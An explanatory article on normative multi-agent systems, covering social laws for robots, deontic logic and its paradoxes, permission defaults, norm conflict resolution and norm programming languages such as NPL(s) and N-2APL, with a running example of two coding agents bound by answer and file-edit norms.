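# Normative multi-agent systems: obligations, prohibitions and sanctions for autonomous agents

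## Autonomous agents, norms and the problem of cooperation

A normative multi-agent system is a group of software agents that choose their own actions, together with explicit rules about what those agents must, must not and may do. The agents can break these rules, but face consequences if they do, such as a fine or a suspension. Computer scientists have studied such systems since the early 1990s. They took the idea from human societies, where people with different aims can share roads, offices and fishing grounds partly because rules exist and somebody enforces them. Much of the recent work concerns agents built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Companies and individuals now use these agents to write software, market products and act for them online.

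An agent here is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) starts from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's account, in which an agent operates without direct human intervention, reacts to changes in its environment, takes the initiative and interacts with other agents. A thermostat does only the first two. A program that reads a bug report, picks a file to change, asks another program about it and runs the tests does all four. A multi-agent system consists of several such programs in one environment, where the actions of each can help or hinder the others.

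### Why a designer cannot simply program cooperation in

When one team writes every agent, it can coordinate them by deciding which agent does what and putting that in the code. Coordination is harder in an open system, where agents with different owners can join and leave. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers this situation through the example of Gofer, a Stanford project to fill a planned building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. Robots would come and go, and nobody would want to reprogram the others each time. Leaving every robot free and settling conflicts as they arose would also work badly, since the robots might have to negotiate, or appeal to a central controller, at every step.

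Their remedy was a social law, a restriction on everyone's behaviour that the designer fixes in advance and that leaves each programmer room to plan. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, robots avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages. The amount of restriction matters. Under one of their traffic laws, every robot circles the whole grid of paths along a single snaking route. The robots never collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100 points a robot may need nearly 10,000 moves to reach the point next to it. A second law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, allows much more direct routes by laying one-way lanes over the grid and giving priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first.

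All of this assumes, as Shoham and Tennenholtz stated explicitly, that each programmer obeys the law and can count on the others to obey it. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that obeying some laws may be irrational if each agent has a different designer. He therefore looked for stable laws, under which no agent can guarantee itself a better result by deviating while the other agent obeys. He proved that in some encounters no such law exists.

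Autonomous agents can fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them all. Suppose agents A and B have different owners and change different parts of one program. Each occasionally needs to ask the other about its part. Giving an answer takes one step of work, and receiving one saves three. If both agents answer, each saves two steps overall, and if neither answers, neither gains anything. But whatever B does, A is one step better off not answering, and the same is true for B. In a single exchange, two agents that count only their own steps will therefore both stay silent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A's owner could program A to be helpful, but that would not make B helpful, and A would do B's research without getting anything in return.

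Cooperation problems already arise among programs in real markets. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes the race among high-frequency trading firms, drawing on economic work by Budish and colleagues. Between Chicago and New York, a new fibre-optic cable cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Each firm had to pay for speed because its rivals did, while the opportunity they were competing for stayed about the same size. Because no firm could penalise another for being fast, nothing enforced restraint.

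Large shared systems have the same difficulty even where nobody is racing. In *The Uses of Norms*, Singh, Arrott and colleagues discuss the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million research project whose instruments and other resources have many independent owners. They conclude that, in general, nobody can guarantee compliance in such a system. Its operators can block forbidden actions by participants they control, but can only detect violations by others and respond after they happen.

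### Norms, breaches and sanctions

A norm is an explicit rule saying what an agent must, must not or may do, which the agent is able to break. Suppose that A and B work under two of them:

- Norm 1: answer a direct question from the other agent within a set number of steps.
- Norm 2: do not edit a file that the other agent has claimed.

Each detected breach costs the agent one sanction point, and three points bring a suspension.

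Norm 1 is an *obligation*, which requires an agent to bring something about, usually by a deadline. Norm 2 is a *prohibition*, which requires an agent not to do something or bring something about. A *permission* leaves an action open, either because a norm expressly allows it or because no norm forbids it. For example, A may edit any file that B has not claimed. A *breach* is an event or state that counts as breaking a norm, such as A saving a change to B's file or the last allowed step passing without an answer. A *sanction* is a consequence that somebody attaches to a breach, or to compliance, to influence later behaviour. Rewards therefore count as sanctions, although A and B face only penalties.

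A sanction applies only if a breach is detected, so some component, agent or institution, usually called the *monitor*, has to decide whether a breach has occurred. If B edits A's file and the monitor misses it, B has broken Norm 2 but receives no sanction.

### What sets a norm apart

A hard constraint makes an action impossible, whereas a norm leaves the action possible but makes it wrong. In the opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, Tina Balke and colleagues contrast a metro station that nobody can enter without a ticket with a train that anyone can board and that an inspector may check. They add that the metro barrier is a doubtful case, since a determined passenger can break through it. For A and B, file-locking software could turn Norm 2 into a hard constraint, a move known as regimentation. Norm 1 cannot be regimented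 this way, because a file lock cannot produce an answer, let alone a useful one. The chapter argues more generally that a designer who cannot force an autonomous agent to fulfil an obligation can only make acting more attractive or failing to act less attractive.

Boella and colleagues give a further reason to leave breaches possible, taken from the computer scientists Meyer and Wieringa. A specification that rules out illegal behaviour contains no instructions for handling it if it occurs anyway.

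Norms, unlike goals, come from outside the agent. A's goal is to finish its part of the program. Norm 2 applies to A whatever A is trying to achieve, and would apply equally to any agent that replaced A. Goals and norms can conflict, for instance when the quickest way to fix A's code is to edit a file that B has claimed. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes coding agents that check for such conflicts before acting. If a goal entails storing user inputs and a privacy norm prohibits that, the agent rejects or revises the goal.

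Authors draw the line between norms and conventions in different places. For Tennenholtz, a convention settles on one joint course of action, such as everybody keeping to the right, while a social law rules some actions out and leaves the agents to choose among the others. Economists and philosophers often use "convention" for a pattern that each party wants to follow as long as the others do. Keeping to the right fits this definition too, because a driver on the wrong side of the road is in danger with or without a fine. Norm 1 does not fit it, because an agent does better by ignoring questions while its partner keeps answering them. The norm therefore needs something else to make agents follow it.

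Finally, agents may all do the same thing without any norm. Anagnou and Salge borrow an example from animal research, in which a dry landscape explains why every animal drinks at the same pool. They propose a test for any group of agents. If the shared behaviour disappears once members can no longer reward or punish one another, the group was maintaining it. They also require that similar groups could have settled on different behaviour, which excludes the trading race, where every market moves toward the highest speed available.

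A norm under their definition need not be a norm under the explicit-rule definition, or vice versa. Anagnou and Salge cite a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. Nobody had written a rule, yet the behaviour has the features of a norm in Anagnou and Salge's sense. Conversely, if A and B ignored Norm 2 every day, it would still be a norm in the explicit sense but would correspond to no regularity in their behaviour. The explicit definition suits a designer, who has to write norms down, but only observation can show whether the agents follow them.

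### From social laws to norms in plain text

Shoham and Tennenholtz's laws were restrictions that a designer worked out beforehand and programmers built into their robots. From the late 1990s on, researchers on electronic institutions instead built the rules into the agents' environment, such as an electronic marketplace, with an explicit specification of what each participant could do at each stage. Agents could not break the rules in institutions specified with the ISLANDER framework and run on the AMELI platform.

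Other researchers wanted agents that could disobey. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen held a symposium on normative multi-agent systems in April 2005, and their introduction to the resulting papers defined the field. They described systems that represent norms explicitly, let agents decide whether to follow them, and specify how far agents can modify them. Seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, followed in 2007, 2009 and 2012. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues, reports on another in 2015.

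The participants did not agree on one theory. The volume from the 2012 seminar offers three definitions of the field: one centred on social rules of behaviour, one on the freedom to break and change norms, and one on the mechanisms for creating and enforcing them. In the seminar report by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2012), *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Natasha Alechina complained that the usual agent programming languages lacked support for deliberating about obligations, prohibitions, sanctions and deadlines. Agents also had to deliberate in a reasonable amount of computing time, which in her view ruled out searching for the schedule with the fewest sanctions.

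The agents of that period were mostly symbolic, meaning that programmers wrote out their beliefs, goals and plans in a formal language, and their norms had to be written the same way. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, give the example of a rule that obliges an agent to pay a fee if it enters a park, written as O(agent_A, pay_fee) IF enters_park. The agent's reasoning engine processes the formula directly, and a designer can sometimes prove that certain bad outcomes will never occur if all agents comply. However, a person has to translate every norm into logic by hand. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) identifies this translation as a limit of the older approaches and language models as a way around it.

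A language-model agent makes decisions by reading text, so its norms can be written as text too. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave simulated marketing agents, chatbot services and fishing companies instructions containing norms adapted from documents written for people, including Meta's advertising policies and a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries. Such norms don't have to be translated into logic, but they then lack a formula that defines what they cover. A programmer of symbolic agents would have had to decide in advance whether B asks A a direct question by writing "not sure this function still works". Here A decides when it reads the message, and the monitor decides again when it looks for breaches, so the two may disagree. Ye and Steinhardt's monitor is also a language model, and its scoring scale includes a value for "uncertain".

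Bădică and colleagues describe the change as one from explicit rules enforced from outside to implicit principles that the agent applies to itself through its training and instructions. This is accurate for how a model comes to understand "privacy" or "politeness", but it overstates the difference. A sentence in an agent's instructions is as explicit as a formula, even if its boundaries are vaguer. Ye and Steinhardt also enforce their norms from outside, in the traditional way. An agent removed by their mechanism earns nothing for the rest of the run.

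The two styles can also work together. Dam and colleagues have a language model turn a team leader's remark, "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours", into a formal commitment that specifies who makes it, to whom, under what condition, and what is to happen. Ordinary software can then check the commitment. Their paper is a proposal. They have built the core of the individual agent but not yet the normative reasoning among several agents, so it offers no evidence yet that teams work better this way.

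Language models make it hard to tell whether a norm caused an agent's behaviour, a difficulty that symbolic agents did not raise. Researchers who studied how norms spread used to build the mechanism themselves, for example by programming agents to learn from punishment, and counted a norm as established once a chosen share of the population had adopted it. Anagnou and Salge report thresholds from 35 to 100 per cent. They argue that this approach does not carry over to language models, because the experimenter did not design their internal mechanisms and may not know them. A language model also has habits from its training. Agent A might answer B's questions promptly because its training text included many examples of people answering questions, and Norm 1 might add nothing. To find out, an experimenter has to run the same two agents without the norm, and then with the norm but without the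 sanction points.

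## What obligations, prohibitions and permissions say

It can be hard to work out what follows from a norm such as "do not edit a file that the other agent has claimed". B may edit the file anyway, which raises the question of what it should do next. The norm may also conflict with another one, or a case may come up that no norm mentions. Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with such questions. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established it in its modern, symbolic form in 1951. Researchers on software agents still start from or argue against standard deontic logic, the system that grew out of his work.

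### Standard deontic logic

The system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it, has one basic operator, O. If p is a statement, such as "A gets an answer", then O(p) means that p is obligatory. The other notions come from O together with negation, written ¬:

- F(p), "p is forbidden", is short for O(¬p). Forbidding B to edit a file means obliging B not to edit it.
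- P(p), "p is permitted", is short for ¬O(¬p). B may edit a file if B has no obligation not to.
- p is optional if neither p nor ¬p is obligatory.

Agent designers rely on the same links. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) points out that negating the content of a prohibition turns it into an obligation, and vice versa. It keeps both forms anyway, because "don't empty the apple orchard" is more natural as a prohibition and "pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps" is more natural as an obligation.

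Three principles govern O. If it is obligatory that p implies q, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory. If p is obligatory, then ¬p is not, so obligations never contradict each other. Every logical truth is obligatory. Few people defend this last principle as a claim about duties, but it keeps the mathematics simple.

Logicians explain the formulas by imagining all the ways the world could be and marking some of them as acceptable. For A and B, the acceptable worlds are those in which both agents answer every question in time and neither edits a file the other has claimed. O(p) is true if p holds in all the acceptable worlds, P(p) if it holds in at least one, and F(p) if it holds in none. At least one world is always acceptable, so p and ¬p cannot both be obligatory. The actual world may not be acceptable, so O(p) does not imply p, and B can break an obligation.

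The logician Alan Anderson showed that one can also define obligation through sanctions. In his version, O(p) means that necessarily, if p fails, then s holds, where s stands for something like "the agent is liable to a sanction". This yields the same logic, apart from a few extra theorems. It matters that s says "liable", because if s meant that B actually received a sanction point, an edit that the monitor missed would imply that B had never had an obligation.

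### Where the standard logic goes wrong

The principles imply that if p is obligatory, so is everything that follows logically from p. "B answers" implies "B answers or deletes A's file". So if B must answer, B also has an obligation to answer or delete the file, which B can fulfil by deleting it. The philosopher Alf Ross raised the problem in 1941 with the example of a letter that somebody must post, and therefore must post or burn. Defenders of the logic reply that the weaker obligation is harmless, since whoever burns the letter has still broken the obligation to post it. That is true, but a monitor that credited agents for each obligation they fulfilled would credit B for deleting the file.

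A related problem arises if B must repair the damage that a faulty merge has done to A's file. Repairing the damage implies that the damage occurred, so the logic makes the damage obligatory too.

Some logicians respond by giving up the principle that obligations pass to their consequences. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the inference but changes what its result means. In this logic, an obligation to post or burn the letter amounts to "there is an obligation to post it or there is an obligation to burn it". This is true because there is an obligation to post the letter, and it does not justify burning it.

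### When an agent has already broken a norm

The most damaging problem for the standard logic concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which van der Torre and Tan describe as obligations that are in force only if another obligation has been violated. Normative systems are full of them, since designers expect agents to break norms and want them to behave reasonably afterwards. Suppose the team adds a rule that if B edits A's file, B must tell A. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm found in 1963 that four statements of the following kind cause trouble:

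1. B must not edit A's file: O(¬edit).
2. It ought to be that, if B does not edit the file, B does not report an edit: O(¬edit → ¬report).
3. If B edits the file, B must report the edit to A: edit → O(report).
4. B edits the file: edit.

The four statements are plainly compatible. Statement 2 only rules out false reports, and the rest describe an agent that breaks a norm and must then send its partner a message. In the standard logic, however, statements 1 and 2 give O(¬report), because whatever follows from obligations is also obligatory. Statements 3 and 4 give O(report) by ordinary reasoning. B is then obliged both to report and not to report, which is impossible in this logic.

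Dropping statement 2 removes the contradiction, but O(¬edit) and O(report) still hold, and the logic combines them into a single, absurd obligation to leave the file alone and report having edited it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses this result, usually called the pragmatic oddity.

Writing the rules differently does not help, because one of them then follows from the other statements. If statement 3 becomes O(edit → report), it follows from statement 1 alone, because B edits nothing in any acceptable world and an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. By the same reasoning, it would be obligatory that if B edits the file, B deletes the whole project. If statement 2 becomes ¬edit → O(¬report), it is true merely because B did edit the file.

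Most logicians therefore introduce a separate operator for conditional obligations. O(report | edit) means that, given an edit, B ought to report it. In an early version by Bengt Hansson, this is true if B reports the edit in the best of the worlds where B edits the file. Logicians then have to decide when a conditional obligation becomes an unconditional one. One option is to require that the condition be true, so that B's edit produces a duty to report. Another is to require only that the condition be obligatory, so that B's duty not to edit produces a duty not to report. Allowing both without restriction brings the contradiction back.

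A common compromise is to apply a conditional duty only once its condition is settled. Before B saves the change, B can still comply with everything by leaving the file alone. Once B saves it, the condition is settled and the duty to report applies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar point about timing against Carmo and Jones, who distinguish "ideal" from "actual" obligations. It argues that both are ordinary obligations in force at different times. The compromise suits software well because a system that logs events can start the duty to report when the edit happens.

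Timing can't resolve the conflict if both norms apply at the same moment. Suppose that if B edits A's file, it must do so on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code. A duty to edit on a branch implies a duty to edit, which Norm 2 forbids. Philosophers know this puzzle through the example of a murderer who ought at least to murder gently. Soldà and colleagues solve it by relaxing the rule against contradictory obligations. In their logic, an obligation and a prohibition of the same thing can coexist once the agent has violated one of them. B has broken Norm 2 by editing, and it can break another norm by not using a branch.

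### Governatori's case against temporal logic

Many norms are about time, and engineers already use a well-tested tool, linear temporal logic, to describe what programs do over time. It treats a run of a program as a sequence of states. A formula can express, for example, that something holds in every state from now on ("always") or in at least one of them ("eventually"). Software can check whether a program's runs satisfy such a formula, so researchers began to write norms as temporal formulas. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that the logic might be unsuitable for norms because it misrepresents those whose breach an agent can compensate for.

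His example is a fictional privacy act, based on Australian law, with three sections:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector has permission to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses its collection but doesn't make that collection permitted. Because the company had no permission to collect personal information, it had none to collect medical information either, and nothing excuses the medical collection. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors,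 and all of them said the medical collection was illegal.

To translate the act, Governatori read a prohibition on collecting as "the company always refrains from collecting". If a permission is the absence of a prohibition, it then becomes "the company does not always refrain", which is the same as "the company eventually collects". Compensation needed an operator of its own. The obvious formula would start the duty to destroy when the company always refrains from collecting and also collects, and that can never happen. With the new operator, his four formulas amount to this:

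1. Without a court order, the company either never collects personal information, or collects some and destroys it then or later.
2. With a court order, it eventually collects personal information.
3. If it never collects personal information, it never collects medical information.
4. If it eventually collects personal information, it eventually collects medical information.

The company in the example satisfies all four formulas. It destroyed what it had collected, it had no court order, and it collected both kinds of information, so formula 3 does not apply and formula 4 is true. A checker using these formulas would therefore pass the company, even though the lawyers would find it in violation.

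The formulas also fail in the other direction, because they express "may" as "eventually will". A company that has a court order and decides not to use it breaks formula 2, which turns its permission into a duty. A company without an order that collects personal information, destroys it and leaves medical information alone breaks formula 4, although Governatori's table counts such conduct as weakly compliant. The unused court order is the stronger counterexample because it involves no breach and no compensation.

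*Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2016), a published reply, made this diagnosis. It also gave formulas in ordinary linear temporal logic that sort every possible run into one of three classes. A run is compliant if the company never collects personal or medical information without a court order. It is weakly compliant if the company collects personal information without an order at least once but destroys it every time, and never collects medical information without an order. It is a violation if the company ever collects medical information without an order, or collects personal information without an order and does not later destroy it. Under these formulas, Governatori's company is in violation, while one of the two companies that his formulas wrongly condemn is compliant and the other is weakly compliant.

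So temporal logic can distinguish legal runs from illegal ones, even where compensation is possible. Governatori anticipated this answer. He accepted that he had shown only that one translation fails, but objected that for any such repair a person must first work out which runs are legal and then write formulas to match. This objection has some force. The act makes the collection of medical information depend on a permission, but the formulas of Alechina and colleagues have no counterpart for "permitted". They use the court order instead, which works because an order is the only source of permission in the act. If a legislature added consent as another source, somebody would have to find and rewrite every affected formula.

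*No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) extended the criticism to software that checks business processes. The later logic of Soldà and colleagues may avoid the problem. It records what is obligatory and forbidden in each state separately from what happens, so a rule about medical information can refer directly to a permission. They show that a substantial part of this logic translates efficiently into linear temporal logic. Temporal logic is therefore adequate, provided that the designer gives obligations and permissions their own symbols.

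### Permission and silence

In the privacy act, a court grants permission. Standard deontic logic treats permission only as the absence of a prohibition, which philosophers call weak permission. An explicit grant is a strong permission, and according to *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024), most researchers think both notions make sense.

They differ when nobody has decided a question. In the standard logic everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional, so it can't represent a matter that the norms don't cover. Real systems have such gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of websites storing people's search data before any law dealt with the practice. Norms 1 and 2 likewise don't cover whether B may read A's private notes. Soldà and colleagues use one formula for explicit evidence that parking is not prohibited and another for a mere lack of evidence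 that it is.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) treats explicit permissions, also called strong permissions, as exceptions that override prohibitions. If A writes "you may edit my settings file today", B can edit the file that day, which Norm 2 would otherwise prohibit.

When no norm covers an act, whether B may do it depends on a default the designer must choose. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) describe permissive closure, under which an agent may do anything that no norm forbids, and prohibitive closure, under which it may do only what somebody has allowed. They recommend the prohibitive default for sensitive acts, such as passing on a user's personal information, and the permissive one for simple acts such as walking or sitting. Weak permission is the same as the permissive default,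 so a designer who adopts the standard definition unchanged has chosen that default.

An explicit permission such as "You may edit the settings file or the test file" normally lets B pick either one. The standard logic does not capture this, because P(p or q) is true as long as one of the two is permitted. Adding a rule that P(p or q) implies both P(p) and P(q) would make any permission imply every other, because P(p) already implies P(p or q), whatever q is. Permission to edit the settings file would then imply permission to edit it or delete the project, and hence permission to delete the project.

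### When norms conflict

Suppose A asks B what would happen if line 40 were removed from A's file, and B can find out only by editing the file. Norm 1 requires an answer and Norm 2 forbids the edit. The norms conflict only because of these circumstances. Standard deontic logic cannot describe this conflict, because one of its principles rules out incompatible obligations. If that principle is deleted, the remaining ones still combine O(p) and O(¬p) into an obligation to bring about a contradiction. Since everything follows from a contradiction, everything becomes obligatory.

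In practice, designers let some norms override others. The simplest method is priority, in which the designer ranks the norms in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* includes such a ranking in its definition of a normative system. People also rank norms when they miss a lunch appointment to take a choking child to hospital. If Norm 2 ranks above Norm 1, B leaves the file alone and A gets no answer. A second method, specificity, treats a narrow norm as an exception to a broad one. A third, recency, lets a later norm replace an earlier one. Specificity and recency can give opposite results, for instance when a broad norm comes after a narrow one.

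Olson and colleagues worked out how to combine the two for an assistant that takes instructions from a person over time. Their example is a patient, Karli, who says "Do not share my medical records" and later, after having children, "You must share my health conditions with my children." The assistant should treat the children as an exception. If Karli gives the same instructions in the opposite order, the assistant should share nothing, even with the children. The researchers proved that their rules give these results in general, and that the rules never class the same act as both permissible and impermissible in the same situation. The outcome depends on how many kinds of behaviour each norm covers and, in some cases, on which came later:

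| Norms stated | Result |
|---|---|
| A prohibition, then an obligation that covers the same behaviour or less | The obligation prevails wherever it applies, as an exception to the prohibition |
| An obligation, then a prohibition that covers the same behaviour or more | The prohibition defeats the obligation completely |
| An obligation and a narrower prohibition, in either order | The prohibition prevails wherever it applies, as an exception to the obligation |
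| An obligation and a prohibition that overlap only in part, in either order | The prohibition prevails in the overlap |

Recency thus matters only if the prohibition is at least as broad as the obligation. Otherwise the prohibition takes precedence, so the rules are cautious overall. If Karli once said "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" and now says "You may share my medical records", the assistant still does not tell the husband about the prescriptions. That seems right for medical privacy, though someone who has forgotten an old instruction may be surprised that it still applies.

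Under the rules, precedence depends on the behaviour that norms cover and not on how specific their circumstances are, which can give odd results. Suppose A tells B "during a release, do not edit the settings file" and a month later says "you may edit the settings file". Both norms cover the same behaviour, so the later one overrides the earlier one, and B may edit the file during a release. Most people would expect the specific rule for releases to still apply.

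Olson and colleagues tested the rules in a dialogue program called SocialBot, which stores users' likes and dislikes and decides whom to tell. In one test, Plato says "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" and then "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct reply is "I can't say." The permission lets SocialBot tell anyone about juice, while the prohibition stops it from telling Socrates about any drink. The prohibition wins because the two overlap only in part. SocialBot gave the correct reply in all 1,536 test dialogues. The researchers generated these dialogues to cover the types of conflict in their theory, and each dialogue concerns a single action, so the result shows that the program applies the rules faithfully but is weaker evidence that the rules match what people mean.

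A more serious limit for normative multi-agent systems is that the program treats every obligation as a permission. "You must share my health conditions with my children" allows the assistant to share them if the occasion arises, but never prompts it to. The theorems can therefore show whether B may edit A's file to answer a question, but not whether B has broken Norm 1 by staying silent.

### Who owes what to whom

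The formula O(answer) leaves out who must answer. Logicians usually add the agent by writing "it ought to be that B brings it about that A has an answer". This differs from "A ought to have an answer", which any helpful agent could fulfil. John Horty objected to defining an agent's duties this way, by what the agent does in the best outcomes. Suppose a gambler with $5 can keep it, or bet it and end up with either $10 or nothing. In the best outcome the gambler has bet and won, so it ought to be that the gambler bets, but betting does not seem to be a duty.

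*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) attaches each obligation to a particular agent and derives it from the average value of the outcomes the agent considers possible. In a standard test case, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and their rescuers do not know which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one kills all ten. If the rescuers block neither, one miner dies. When both shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so the rescuers ought to block neither, even though they can save all ten only by blocking a shaft.

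A directed obligation names both the agent that bears it and the agent to whom it is owed. If B owes A an answer, A has a standing that other agents lack. A can release B by writing "never mind, I found it". If no answer comes, A has grounds for complaint, and B should make amends to A. If a third agent, C, asks B the same question, B has two obligations with the same content, and answering A does not discharge the one to C. The formal commitments that Dam and colleagues extract from a team's messages work this way, since each records who made the promise and to whom.

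Direction also helps with some conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes somebody who has promised Jones to meet him now and promised Smith not to. If these obligations are written as O(meet) and O(¬meet), they contradict each other. If the formulas also record that one promise is owed to Jones and the other to Smith, the obligations still conflict, but the agent can see whom to ask for a release. Similarly, in the case of A's question about line 40, A is owed the answer and has also claimed the file, so B can ask A for permission to edit it.

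## Writing norms as programs

Before a program can apply Norm 1, somebody has to settle details that "answer a direct question within a set number of steps" leaves to common sense. A machine-readable version of the two norms needs at least these parts:

| Part | Norm 1 | Norm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The agent that receives the question | The agent that has not claimed the file |
| When it starts | A direct question arrives | The other agent claims a file |
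| What it requires | An answer | No edits to that file |
| When it lapses | The asker withdraws the question | The claimant releases the file |
| Deadline | A set number of steps after the question | None |
| What follows a breach | One sanction point | One sanction point |

The original wording omits some of this. If A finds the answer alone and withdraws the question, a person would understand that B no longer has to reply. A program will go on counting steps and record a breach unless the norm includes a condition under which it lapses. The deadline is just as necessary, because without one B could always still answer tomorrow. García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues point out in *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions* that nobody can sanction an agent for failing to act unless it had to act by a certain time.

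### A complete example: NPL(s)

The Normative Programming Language, or NPL, uses a notation close to that of Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer writes facts and if-then rules. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, extended it to NPL(s) by giving sanctions rules of their own. A norm that creates an obligation has this form:

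```
norm name: condition
   -> obligation(agent, maintenance condition, goal, deadline)
```

When the condition becomes true, the interpreter, which is the program that runs the norms, creates an obligation for the agent. The obligation starts out *active* and ends in one of three states:

- *fulfilled*, if the goal becomes true before the deadline
- *unfulfilled*, if the deadline comes first
- *inactive*, if the maintenance condition stops being true, for instance because A has withdrawn the question

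The norm can then name sanction rules for any of these final states. A rule for "unfulfilled" might impose a fine, and one for "fulfilled" might pay a reward. Each sanction rule can have its own condition. If that condition holds, the rule produces a fact of the form `sanction(agent, content)`.

Yan and colleagues illustrate the language with a small program for two agents, alice and bob. Its first norm applies whenever a certain value is above 5, and gives alice three seconds to bring about a goal called `b(0)`. Its second norm puts bob in charge of collecting fines. The program runs as follows:

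1. A fact with the value 20 appears. Since 20 is more than 5, alice now has an active obligation.
2. Three seconds pass and alice has not achieved `b(0)`. The obligation becomes unfulfilled, so the interpreter turns to the first sanction rule.
3. That rule fines an agent unless it is in an emergency. No fact records an emergency for alice, so the rule produces `sanction(alice,fine(20))`.
4. The system also contains the fact `extra(10)`, a multiplier. Together with the fine, it activates the second norm, and bob must apply a fine of 20 × 10 = 200 within two seconds.
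5. If bob does this, the story ends. If not, a second sanction rule produces a fact calling for bob's removal from the system.

If alice had been in an emergency, the obligation would still have ended as unfulfilled, but alice would have paid nothing. The program thus determines whether an agent broke a norm separately from what should happen to the agent. Without the multiplier, the second norm would never start, and alice's fine would remain a fact, but nobody would have to act on it.

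The interpreter only works out which sanctions are due. An agent, or the environment the agents work in, has to carry them out. Here bob collects the fine because a norm requires it, and a further sanction backs up that norm. Yan and colleagues assume that the environment removes bob if that becomes necessary. Any such chain of enforcers has to end with something that acts without a norm requiring it to.

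The norms for A and B can take the same form:

```
overdue(Q) :- asked_at(Q,S) & limit(K) & now(T) & T > S+K .

norm n1: asked(From,To,Q)
   -> obligation(To, not withdrawn(Q), answered(To,Q), overdue(Q))
      if unfulfilled: point(To,Q) .

norm n2: claimed(Owner,F) & partner(Owner,Other)
   -> prohibition(Other, claimed(Owner,F), edited(Other,F), false)
      if unfulfilled: point(Other,F) .

sanction-rule point(Agent,Case) -> sanction(Agent, one_point(Case)) .

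norm n3: points(Agent,N) & N >= 3
   -> obligation(monitor, true, suspended(Agent), '1 minute') .
```

Words that begin with a capital letter are variables. The first line defines a question Q as overdue if somebody asked it at step S and the current step T is more than K steps later. The team can change the limit K without editing the norm. Norm 2 has `false` as its deadline, a condition that never comes true, so the prohibition lasts as long as the claim. The last norm makes the monitor suspend an agent that has three points, and relies on another component to count them.

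Even a program this short is easy to get wrong. The fact `edited(b,f)` has to mean that B has edited the file since A claimed it. Otherwise B breaks Norm 2 as soon as A claims a file that B worked on last week. The program may also fail to sanction repeated breaches. Yan and colleagues explain the four states only for obligations, but if prohibitions work the same way, Norm 2 becomes unfulfilled at B's first edit and stays unfulfilled, so B can keep editing that file without further sanction. To sanction every edit, the team would have to write a norm that starts afresh with each one.

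Separate sanction rules are useful when the right response depends on an agent's history. In Yan and colleagues' main case study, agents run a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yoghurt and other liquids. If a bottle contains the wrong amount and the agent controlling the valve has a poor record, one rule makes the agent correct its estimate of the liquid's flow rate. After three violations in a row, another rule starts the valve's cleaning procedure, since residue may be clogging it. The norm about filling bottles stays the same. Yan and colleagues have programmed this system but have not yet tested it in the real plant, so the case study shows what the language can express but not whether it improves the filling.

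### Sanctions inside the norm

Other languages put the sanction in the norm itself. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a language designed for agents that weigh norms against their own goals. An N-2APL norm consists of a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. In one example, while a conference's organisers are collecting reviews, a reviewer with an assigned paper must return the review before the notification phase starts or be blacklisted. The agent receives the obligation, deadline and sanction in a single message, which helps it decide whether to comply. An agent incurs the sanction only once for missing an obligation, but every time it breaks a prohibition.

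N-2APL is a language for programming the agents, and 2OPL is its counterpart for programming the organisation around them. Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues connected the two in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*. Their test case was GeoSense, a game that mixes real and virtual elements. A poster by Dybalova (2014) gives one of its norms. When a coin appears on the map, a group of pursuers must occupy the four positions around it within 15 units of time, or lose 300 points. Both the obligation and the penalty apply to the group as a whole.

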